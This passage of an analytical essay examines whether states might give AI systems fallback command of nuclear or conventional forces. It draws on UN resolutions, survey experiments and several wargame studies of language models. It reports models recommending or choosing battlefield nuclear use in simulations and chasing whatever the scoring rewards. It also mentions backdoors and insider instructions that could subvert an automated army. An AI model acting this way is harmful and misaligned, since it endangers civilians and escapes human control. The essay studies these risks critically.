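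Russia opposed the resolution, arguing that the nuclear states should first discuss the matter among themselves. It also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, these were the first talks of their kind under UN auspices. The Assembly's resolution takes note of assurances from China, the United States, France and Britain, but cites none from Russia.

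A Russian promise would probably matter more than any of the others, because Perimeter's modernised command post can reportedly work automatically. Russia may still keep a person in the last step, as the Soviet Union apparently did, but outsiders have less evidence of this than they do for the other four.

The American position has also hardened. In 2024 the United States voted for a broader resolution on AI in the military domain. In 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution, which set up the Geneva talks. The United Nations recorded that the Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5. The American delegation warned that the text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. This objection applies to almost any international rule, even a sensible one.

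The latest appeal came on 4 December 2026, at a UN conference of the 75 countries that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. These countries, which have given up nuclear weapons and so have no launch decisions to make, called on nuclear states to ensure human control of their weapons. They also warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

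### Where AI is in use

The American military already uses AI in its nuclear command, and official statements suggest that it does so mainly to handle information. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they helped it analyse "vast data streams". His predecessor had said in October 2024 that advanced AI gave "decision advantage" and strengthened deterrence. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, cited both statements in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

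In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and had used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Some nuclear work continued, they wrote, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

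These accounts are compatible, because Strategic Command can depend on AI to sort data while the Pentagon as a whole spends most of its effort elsewhere. Neither describes an AI with authority to launch. The phrase "integral to the mission" is too vague to show how much the software influences the president's decision. A program that detects network intruders has little influence on that decision, but one that ranks the likely explanations for a radar signal could have a great deal.

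Kimball worries about this second kind of use, arguing that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of the key decisions and the plans behind them. Field describes an experiment that supports Kimball's concern. Pilots told researchers they wouldn't trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted one with no other evidence, and afterwards they said there had been some. Horowitz feared that a future Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false alarm in 1983, might not use his own judgement.

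Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and a strong advocate of military AI, but he made an exception for nuclear command. In *Arms Control Today* in September 2025, he argued that the problem goes beyond keeping a human in charge of the launch, because AI can also enter the many systems that human relies on. If he is right, the 2022 promise addresses more of the danger than the one Biden and Xi made, because it also covers "informing" decisions. The 2022 promise is also much harder to keep, since someone has to decide which uses of AI are critical and how much a person must do to count as involved.

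### When no authorised human can be reached

These promises are easiest to apply when a leader is alive and in contact, but a fallback is meant for when no leader is. The table applies the wording of three of the promises to some possible arrangements. The governments themselves have not given these interpretations.

| Arrangement | US and China, 2024 | US, Britain and France, 2022 | General Assembly, 2025 |
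|---|---|---|---|
| AI sorts warning data and a leader decides | Consistent | Consistent if people check its work | Consistent if people oversee it |
| AI concludes that the leaders are dead and releases codes to a crew, who may refuse | Probably consistent | Doubtful, since the AI makes a critical judgement | Doubtful |
| A leader approves a response in advance and AI launches it when nobody answers | Unclear | Contrary, unless advance approval counts as involvement | Probably contrary |
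| AI decides for itself whether to retaliate | Contrary | Contrary | Contrary |
| AI takes command of conventional missiles | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

The advance approval in the third row matters most for a state that fears decapitation. Its government could argue that a human controlled the decision, months or years before the machine acted on it. Officials could make a similar argument for Eisenhower's instructions, since a commander who used them would have been acting on the president's orders. The American law on AI doesn't clearly settle the point. It requires human action in carrying out "decisions by the President", and officers could arguably meet that requirement by turning keys on an order that an AI had sent under a plan the president had approved.

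On a stricter reading, human control means that some person must be able to say no at the time of the launch. If every authorised person is dead or out of reach, the machine must do nothing. Most people would probably take the promises to mean this. But a state that accepted this reading would have to rely on human successors and officers for its retaliation, and a government that doubted they would survive might prefer the looser reading. None of the promises explicitly rules the looser reading out. A single sentence could do so, such as a promise that no automated system will order or release a nuclear weapon when authorised humans cannot be reached.

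Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Even a precise promise would be hard to check. Satellites can photograph missile silos and warhead depots, but they can't show what a computer in a bunker will do when it loses its communication links. Engineers could also change its software after an inspection.

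In 1964, Lyndon Johnson inaccurately claimed that he alone controlled the use of American nuclear weapons, and he never corrected the claim. A government with a secret AI fallback commander would have similar motives to say that humans were in control, which is another reason to treat official promises with caution.

The promises also leave out conventional forces, which the last row of the table covers, so a government could put missile and drone units like Iran's under an AI commander without breaking any promise. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the text, which left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

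## Experiments on automated threats and on AI in simulated crises, 2023 to 2026

A state that openly broke its promises to keep humans in control might make its nuclear threats more believable. Such threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would be suicidal, because the target expects the leader to back off at the last moment. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared these standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can win, provided the other driver can still swerve. Giving the launch decision to a computer could have a similar effect, since the risk of retaliation wouldn't deter a computer unless somebody programmed it to take that risk into account.

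Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. (Horowitz is the political scientist who doubted in 2019 that the United States would build an AI launch system.)

### Threatening Britain over Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Every respondent first read a version with a vague threat, in which Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

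Respondents then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of missiles or strike aircraft. Half read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected the forbidden attack, and that a computer would make the final decision. In both cases, British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order.

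The first survey, in September 2023, sampled 800 British adults. After the vague threat, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent, and respondents also became less willing to help Estonia in ways Putin hadn't forbidden. But the explicit threats also worked against Russia's interests, making respondents see it as more dangerous, favour more military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

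Respondents who read about the AI system put the chance of a Russian launch 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 percent, compared with 10.9 percent). Automation did not significantly change views on the Russian threat, military spending or disarmament, perhaps because any explicit threat had already moved those views about as far as they would go.

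Respondents also thought a mistaken launch, in which the weapon fires even though NATO has obeyed, was over 13 points more likely with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear might encourage a target to give in. But giving in protects the target less if the weapon may fire anyway. Taken at face value, the averages imply that automation increased the perceived danger of obeying Putin about as much as the perceived danger of defying him. A respondent who cared only about avoiding a nuclear strike therefore had little new reason to back down, yet opposition to crossing the line still grew.

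Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 adults in February 2024. They dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might let a human override it. In October 2024 they gave the same wording to 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both explicit versions in random order.

| Effect of automation, compared with a human-controlled threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
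|---|---|---|---|
| Is a launch more believable? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Are people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Does an accident seem likelier? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not clearly (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report that the gain in belief was over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 citizens, presumably the 2024 sample.

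The theory predicts that people will find an automated threat more believable and will back down for that reason. Only the 2023 sample, which read the strongest wording, showed both effects. In 2024, the public found the automated threat more believable but was not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge and preferred to avoid the worst outcome, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

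Chance is a third possibility. Nine percent of 117 MPs is about ten people. On the full seven-point scale of support, the difference was 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4 percent of the time. The test appears to have been only for a difference in the predicted direction, and a test for a difference in either direction would give a p-value of roughly 0.08. Experiments on sitting legislators are rare, so the result is worth taking seriously, but it needs repeating.

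### From a survey answer to a real threat

The experiments provide some evidence that automation could help one state coerce another. They are much weaker evidence on whether a state would build such a system, because the respondents were in the position of its targets. Schwartz and Horowitz think that most leaders are unlikely to build one.

The scenario also removed the hardest part of making the threat, getting anyone to believe the machine exists, because respondents read that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. A real government would be reluctant to show an enemy its source code, and if automated threats work, it has a reason to falsely claim to have such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a target may not need to be certain, and that spies or intercepted messages could support the claim. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary how sure respondents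 were.

More importantly for fallback command, Putin's threat in the scenario is offensive. He is trying to keep land he has just seized, and the doubt is whether he would start a nuclear war over it. A dead hand is for retaliating after an attack that has already happened. Few people would doubt that a country wants to retaliate after a nuclear strike on its capital, but they might doubt that anyone is left to give the order. The 9 and 13 points therefore cannot simply carry over to a dead hand, because its automation makes up for a leader's absence rather than his unwillingness to act.

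The experiment also compared a computer with Putin himself, but a state that fears decapitation would more likely be choosing between a computer and an officer with pre-delegated authority. Schwartz and Horowitz note that delegating to officers can also make a threat more credible, because it weakens the leader's control. Their experiment did not test this option, which might have worked just as well as the computer.

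### Language models in nuclear crises

Other researchers have put language models in the role of leaders or their advisers. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reported on a 2024 wargame in which all five models tested escalated, in some cases to nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old, and more recent studies used much more capable ones.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to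 a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was evidently GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

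All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and Claude never did. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear move with a more extreme one. In one case, GPT-5.2 had ordered several battlefield strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into an attack on cities.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing badly. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Whoever escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models weren't given the numerical value of each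 action, but they were shown how territory shifted after each turn, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede.

The scoring can't fully explain the models' behavior, though, because all three were scored the same way and still behaved differently. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its appearances and lost every game against the other two models.

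### Deadlines and instructions

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the player with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all of its deadline games and won 75 percent of them. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with deadlines. Claude had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 and was unprepared when that restraint ended.

Payne concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure may be dangerous under it. The warning is sensible, but the games also differed in their stories. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while some of the games with deadlines had far more desperate stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, players were told that defeat would destroy their political system and that "all options must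 be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

Small changes in instructions can also have large effects. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in the last round of an imaginary contest. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country against one without nuclear weapons. A launch would guarantee victory, retaliation was impossible, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent called the exercise an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

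In one version, the model's side was about to win anyway. When prompted in English, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Opus launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was about to lose.

Translating the prompt into Japanese cut Sonnet's launch rate in the winning position from 40 percent to zero. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and added an order to do all the reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 percent, though the order should have changed nothing. With an order to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries more associations with their victims, and Sonnet's reasoning did mention moral consequences more often when it was in Japanese. Language made little difference to four of the nine models,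 which launched almost every time in every language.

### Why the studies disagree

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios about real countries, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models answered every version of each question five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

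Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Pressure in the wording mattered less than in the other studies. When the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and that some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear threats and use rose significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. The country being advised mattered more, with models recommending a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States.

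GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare them.

| | Payne | Touchent | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Recommend one final move | Answer a multiple-choice question |
| What the set-up rewarded | Escalating further than the opponent | Winning, which a launch guaranteed | Nothing |
| How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use | 64% of appearances | 100% of English runs when already winning | Under 2% of escalation answers |

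Part of the gap between the first and last columns comes from the number of chances a player had to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That leaves more than half of the 64 percent unexplained. The scoring and the opponent's behaviour probably account for much of the rest.

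GPT-5.2 seems to pursue whatever the set-up presents as success, so none of these figures is its "real" tendency to use nuclear weapons. A government designing a fallback commander would write the set-up itself, which would give it some control over the result, but it would also have to foresee how the model would interpret its instructions in a war.

Jensen and colleagues found that models' answers varied even when the instructions were identical. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often. The researchers collected no answers from human experts, so we don't know whether people would have been more consistent.

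### The tests that are missing

These simulations do not test fallback command. Payne's models played the leaders, so they never had to find out whether a leader was still alive. In the other two studies, the model advised a government that could accept or reject its recommendation. In the closest scenario among the published examples, from Jensen and colleagues, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. But the model is still advising a state, and its options don't include waiting for more information.

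A direct test would give a model authority that takes effect only if the model loses contact with its commanders. In some runs, an attack would have killed the commanders. In others, they would still be alive, but a cable would have failed or a simulated attack would have leaked into the live warning system, as happened at NORAD in 1979. Researchers could then count how often the model acted when the commanders were alive and how often it failed to act when they were dead. They could also check whether the model gave up its authority when a commander regained contact. Officers would need to take the same test, because the alternative to the model is a person, who also makes mistakes.

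Such a test would have to be large. Opus launched in none of the 30 English runs in which its side was already winning, but a model with a true launch rate of nearly 10 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of not launching in 30 runs. It would take about 3,000 runs without an error to show with the same confidence that a model errs less than once in a thousand runs. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like the simulated ones.

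The survey evidence also lacks an experiment on decapitation. Such an experiment would ask officials whether they would recommend killing an enemy's leader if an officer, a computer or nobody was ready to retaliate. If the officer deterred them as well as the computer did, a state would have much less reason to choose the computer.

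## Would states give fallback command to AI?

No state is publicly known to have authorized an AI to take command if its leaders are lost, so any answer is a forecast.

1. An enemy can find and kill a state's leaders quickly.
2. The enemy can also kill or cut off the people who would take over, or the leaders may not trust those people.
3. A state can copy an AI, spread the copies over many sites and leave them waiting.
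4. An AI can judge more situations than a fixed rule can.
5. A threatened state will therefore prefer an AI as its fallback commander.

A state that fears a leadership strike would not necessarily give fallback command to an AI, because it has to compare the AI with other fallbacks. Human successors might be dead or disloyal, and a simple sensor system like Perimeter's follows rigid rules. A government would have to find both options inadequate before an AI looked like the best choice.

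### Finding the leaders and their replacements

The war in Iran is good evidence that an enemy can find a state's leaders. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), Israeli intelligence had watched the almost weekly meetings of Ali Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of a year. When it learned that the meeting on 28 February had moved from the evening to the morning, the planners moved the attack too. A new AI platform searched data from hacked street cameras, payment systems and internet hubs for clues to where leaders were. By late March the Israeli military counted more than 250 senior officials killed. (These details come from unnamed Israeli officials, who had some reason to advertise their success.)

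But Khamenei was an easy target. He was above ground when he died, even though he had tunnels and bunkers beneath him, talks had broken off, and American forces had gathered nearby. Israeli officials said they couldn't explain why he hadn't taken shelter. In early March, Israel bombed the building in Qom where the assembly that chooses the supreme leader was expected to gather, but the members were unharmed because they had met online. Iran's air defences had also collapsed at the start of the war, so Israeli aircraft could patrol over the country constantly. A nuclear-armed state with working air defences and more careful leaders would be a much harder target, though a missile fired from close by could still reach those leaders within minutes.

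Replacing a dead commander doesn't always help for long. In *Israel says it has killed newly appointed Iranian army chief*, AlTaher (2025) reported Israel's statement that it had killed General Ali Shadmani four days after he took over the wartime headquarters from a man it had also killed. Iran International's *52 senior Iranian officials and commanders killed in US and Israeli attacks* includes Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, who died in his hideout. Some commanders killed in the June 2025 strikes reportedly died in a secure bunker at an urgent meeting. According to Iran International, which opposes Iran's government, a fake message had called them there. If so, Israel used the command network itself to gather its targets, which should worry anyone planning a human succession.

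Even so, Iran kept filling the posts. Keath and Rising (2026), in *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran*, described a leadership that was divided over the country's future but firmly in charge, and the Inquirer found that more militant subordinates had often replaced the dead. Naming more successors makes it less likely that all of them will be killed. Suppose each has an even chance of dying before he can act. The chance that all of them die is 12.5 percent (0.5³) with three successors and about 1.6 percent with six. This assumes that their deaths are independent, which they are not if the successors meet together, but keeping six people apart is much cheaper than building an AI to replace them.

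So it is more plausible that an enemy could cut the successors off during the first hours, or that the ruler would not trust them, than that an enemy could kill them. Iran's provincial commands were meant to survive being cut off in this way.

### What copies and judgement would add

Unlike a general, an AI commander can be copied. If a state keeps copies at ten sites, an attacker who destroys nine of them has not removed it. However, each copy needs electricity, information about the attack and a working link to the weapons, and an attack heavy enough to stop a government from giving orders would probably disrupt all three. American doctrine requires nuclear command to be survivable and enduring as well as timely, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The whole network has to meet that standard, and copying the AI does little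 to protect the other parts.

Officers also need communication links, but they can manage with worse ones, such as a courier or a civilian radio broadcast. A computer that has lost its sensors can detect little beyond the loss itself. Copies of the AI also bring back the "multiple presidents" problem of human succession, since two copies that lost contact with each other could each act as commander. The state would need to rank them, much as it ranks human successors.

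AI has an advantage over older machines in judgement. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that systems built from if-then rules do well in predictable settings and often badly in new ones. Sealed orders have the same weakness. A leader could tell an AI what they wanted to achieve, and the AI could apply that aim to a situation that no rule or order covered.

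*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) argued that machines could not command because command requires abductive reasoning, which means working out the likeliest explanation from incomplete evidence, and no amount of data or computing power would supply it. That claim now looks weak, since current models routinely diagnose faults in unfamiliar software from a few clues. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argued that commercial AI succeeds partly because the institutions around it provide favourable conditions, which war may not. Better models do not answer this objection so easily, and conditions would be extremely unfavourable in the hours after a strike on the capital.

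A ruler also may not want a machine that acts after his death to have wide discretion. If he approves a fixed rule like Perimeter's, he knows roughly what he has approved. Flexibility is a good reason to prefer an AI to Perimeter's sensors, but a colonel in a bunker can handle unforeseen cases too, so this advantage matters much only to a ruler who has ruled out relying on the colonel.

### The ruler who fears his generals

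Some rulers have ruled out giving fallback command to an officer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that autocrats often distrust their armed forces and promote officers for loyalty instead of skill. Such a ruler may at first dislike AI because he wants all control for himself, but it could let him rely on fewer soldiers and reduce the number of people who might refuse a launch order. Nouwens (2025) makes a similar argument about China in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. She writes that if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyalty.

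A ruler's distrust of his officers also affects who he would want in command after he is killed or cut off. An ambitious officer who already holds the codes and would take over at that point has a motive to bring it about. The ruler may also doubt that his generals would avenge him. With the capital destroyed and their own families perhaps still alive, they might prefer to negotiate. A machine with no ambitions and no family avoids both problems, at least if it works as intended.

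Several writers on AI expect rulers to find this attractive. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even powerful rulers now need many people to cooperate, and that AI systems loyal to one person could remove this constraint. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what governments dare to command.

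But a ruler who replaces generals with software starts to depend on the engineers who build and maintain it, and he may understand them less well than he understands generals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build an automated army that obeys him completely, and also how others could take it over through backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders or a cyberattack. An engineer might be able to hide a backdoor alone, whereas a general planning a coup has to recruit other officers, any of whom may inform on him.

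*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects that machine loyalty is only simulated, and that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. The first objection would not trouble most rulers, because they need obedience and have always had to accept simulated loyalty from people. A ruler can also test a machine in thousands of simulated decapitation strikes, but he can never see what his generals do after his death. The second objection is more serious, because a machine that passes those tests might still behave differently in a real war.

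A ruler in this position could also choose an intermediate option, a machine that releases the launch codes to officers only after it finds strong evidence of an attack. Until then, the officers would have no codes to use in a coup. This addresses the officer's motive to silence the ruler, but not the ruler's fear that the generals won't retaliate. A ruler who mainly fears a coup would probably choose this over an AI that launches by itself.

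### Forces without officers nearby

Drones may create a need for AI command that does not depend on distrust. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how automation is moving up the chain of command. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones. The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and plans the rest of the swarm's manoeuvres. The human then moves up a level, and in principle this could repeat until the top commander is the only human left in the chain.

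If an enemy killed the few people directing such a force, there might be no major or captain nearby to inherit command. The state could give authority to the mechanics and guards at the launch sites, but they would not know how to run the campaign. It would then be choosing between an AI and no commander, and the AI would be far easier to choose than if a human officer could take over. A cautious state would instead program its drones to land when they lose contact, but a state that was losing a war might not want a strike on one building to ground its whole force.

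Torges also thinks competition will push states this way, because once a rival automates its forces, matching it can become "a forced move". That is plausible for the speed of conventional forces but much less convincing for a dead hand. If a rival's weapons will fire after its leaders die, a state has a reason not to kill those leaders, but its own leaders are no easier to kill than before.

The history of Perimeter is also evidence that states would not copy one another's systems. Perimeter has been public knowledge since 1993, and the United States never built a system like it, despite Lowther and McGiffin's article. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that states would be safer if, instead of racing, they insisted that their adversaries keep humans in control, because an autonomous system might pursue a military objective without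 human compassion. But a state that merely suspects its rival has an AI commander may react less calmly.

### Why rulers may refuse anyway

Singer, the American analyst of military technology, thinks the scenario misunderstands politics because leaders are too confident to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share decisions than elected ones. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for using AI in nuclear decisions.

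That is useful evidence about China's priorities, but a secret nuclear programme is the least likely kind to appear in published requests. The argument about confidence is also stronger for a first strike than for a fallback. A reader made this objection in a comment on Singer's article, citing Perimeter as a precedent for automating a second strike. A fallback would take over only once the leader was dead, so he would lose no decision he could still have made. While alive, though, he would give up the certainty that nothing will fire without him, and the record suggests that leaders value this highly. Eisenhower worried about every word of his instructions, and Soviet leaders kept Perimeter switched off in normal times. A ruler who wanted an AI fallback would probably insist on activating it himself, so, like Perimeter, it would be no use if a surprise attack came before he switched it on.

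States can also address the fear of a leadership strike without AI. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that strengthening a state's ability to retaliate would reduce the temptation to automate, at least for defensive purposes. Submarines and mobile missiles are expensive, but states buy them for other reasons anyway, and these weapons give human successors days instead of minutes to take over. States can also name more successors at almost no cost.

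Officers have also performed well enough so far. Iranian officers kept firing after their commanders died, and no officer with pre-delegated authority is known to have launched a nuclear weapon without cause. This is weak evidence about a nuclear decapitation, which has never happened. But an AI would still be useful only to the extent that it improved on officers. Suppose a weakly protected state's leaders have a 40 percent chance of being silenced, and its officers would then retaliate 90 percent of the time. By the retaliation formula, an AI that did so 95 percent of the time would raise the overall chance of retaliation from 96 to 98 percent. Few governments would accept a new risk of accidental nuclear war for a gain of two percentage points.

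Horowitz notes that military organisations tend to want weapons that work and that they can control, and that the difficulty of fully testing AI has already slowed its adoption by American forces. But he allows that, in theory, a state that truly feared decapitation might be more willing to automate.

### Why conventional forces may come first

States need a fallback commander with good judgement more in conventional war than in nuclear war. Singer compares nuclear war to setting fire to a haystack, which needs little help from AI, and conventional war to finding one moving needle after another in it. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war, by contrast, both sides had to keep finding new targets, and American forces struck more than 10,000 in Iran.

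| | Nuclear fallback | Conventional fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after the leaders are lost | One or a few, mostly planned in advance | Thousands, over weeks |
| What an AI adds to officers | Little, unless the ruler distrusts them | Coordination, and command where no officers are left |
| Experience to learn from | Simulations only | Every new war |
| Cost of acting by mistake | Possibly a nuclear war | Unwanted attacks that could widen a war |
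| Official promises of human control | Several | None of the nuclear promises apply |

Iran's isolated units could keep up drone attacks, but they struggled to make many missiles arrive together. An AI might help with this even when communication links were down. If every province had the same program, the same plan and an accurate clock, each copy could work out when the others would fire and join in without a message. Human commanders could follow a timetable written beforehand, but as the war changed, they couldn't all revise it in the same way. The copies would lose this advantage once they had different information, because they might then reach different conclusions. For example, one province might lose half its launchers without the copies elsewhere receiving that information.

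Schwartz and Horowitz consider automated drones much less risky than automated nuclear launch because drones do less damage. That makes a conventional AI fallback easier to approve, and probably easier to keep after its first mistake. It would still not be safe, because a missile force that kept choosing targets in a nuclear-armed neighbour could start the larger war that the nuclear promises are meant to prevent.

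China's army is giving drones and robotic dogs at the front more freedom to move and fire, but it keeps command at headquarters with people. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen describes a "virtual commander" at a military college in Shijiazhuang that researchers modelled on human generals, including their flaws. It holds supreme command over all branches of the armed forces in computer war games. Outside the laboratory, China forbids AI to lead its forces, because only the party's Central Military Commission may mobilise them. After a strike on headquarters, the machines at the front would still have whatever freedom they had before.

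### A gradual route

A government could end up with AI in command of its forces without ever directly deciding to put it there, by making four smaller decisions that are each defensible. This sequence is a forecast, and only its first stage describes present practice.

1. **AI advises.** Militaries already use software that turns large amounts of data into recommendations for commanders, as IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes. One Chinese system, developed at a police engineering university, combines language models with data analysis to help plan tasks inside command networks, according to Defense One (2025). In nuclear forces, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how early-warning information is processed, verified and presented.
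2. **AI drafts the standing orders.** An AI could avoid the usual choice between instructions that are too specific and too loose by writing separate ones for ten thousand cases. The leader would sign them all, after reading perhaps twenty.
3. **AI keeps the orders current.** In a crisis, targets move and units are lost. The AI would revise the orders every hour, and its revisions would take effect unless somebody objected.
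4. **AI carries out the orders when contact is lost.** At first an officer would confirm each one. Later, in drone units with few officers, confirmation might become a formality or disappear.

By the third stage, a person would still have formally approved everything. But the officer who inherited command would receive orders that an AI had written for a situation that an AI had described to him, and he would have little other information.

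As a military comes to trust AI at one stage, it could move to the next. The Modern War Institute at West Point observes that people are slow to trust algorithms but trust them more as they prove reliable, even despite evidence that the machine is wrong in a particular case. The Soviet VRYAN program shows that advice can do harm at the first stage. Horowitz and colleagues recount that intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what Soviet leaders already believed about American plans, so its calculations made them more afraid.

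Military leaders may not conclude that AI should replace human operators, although the 2026 paper on arms control predicts that they "inevitably" will. Horowitz describes how enthusiasm for a new technology often gives way to a "trust gap", in which people trust it less than they should, and how an early accident can make a military abandon a system. A single drone unit that attacked the wrong country after losing contact could delay the shift to AI by years.

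The fourth stage is also a different sort of decision from the first three, because somebody has to connect the software to the weapons and remove the step that stops it from using them. In the nuclear case, this would mean breaking or reinterpreting several governments' promises. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before adequate safeguards exist, but an advisory role falls well short of launch authority. As a rough guess, some state will more likely than not have drones by the late 2030s that continue a campaign under AI direction after their headquarters is gone. A nuclear force that an AI could launch with no human step seems unlikely in the same period, with perhaps a one-in-twenty chance.

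### The likeliest and least likely adopters

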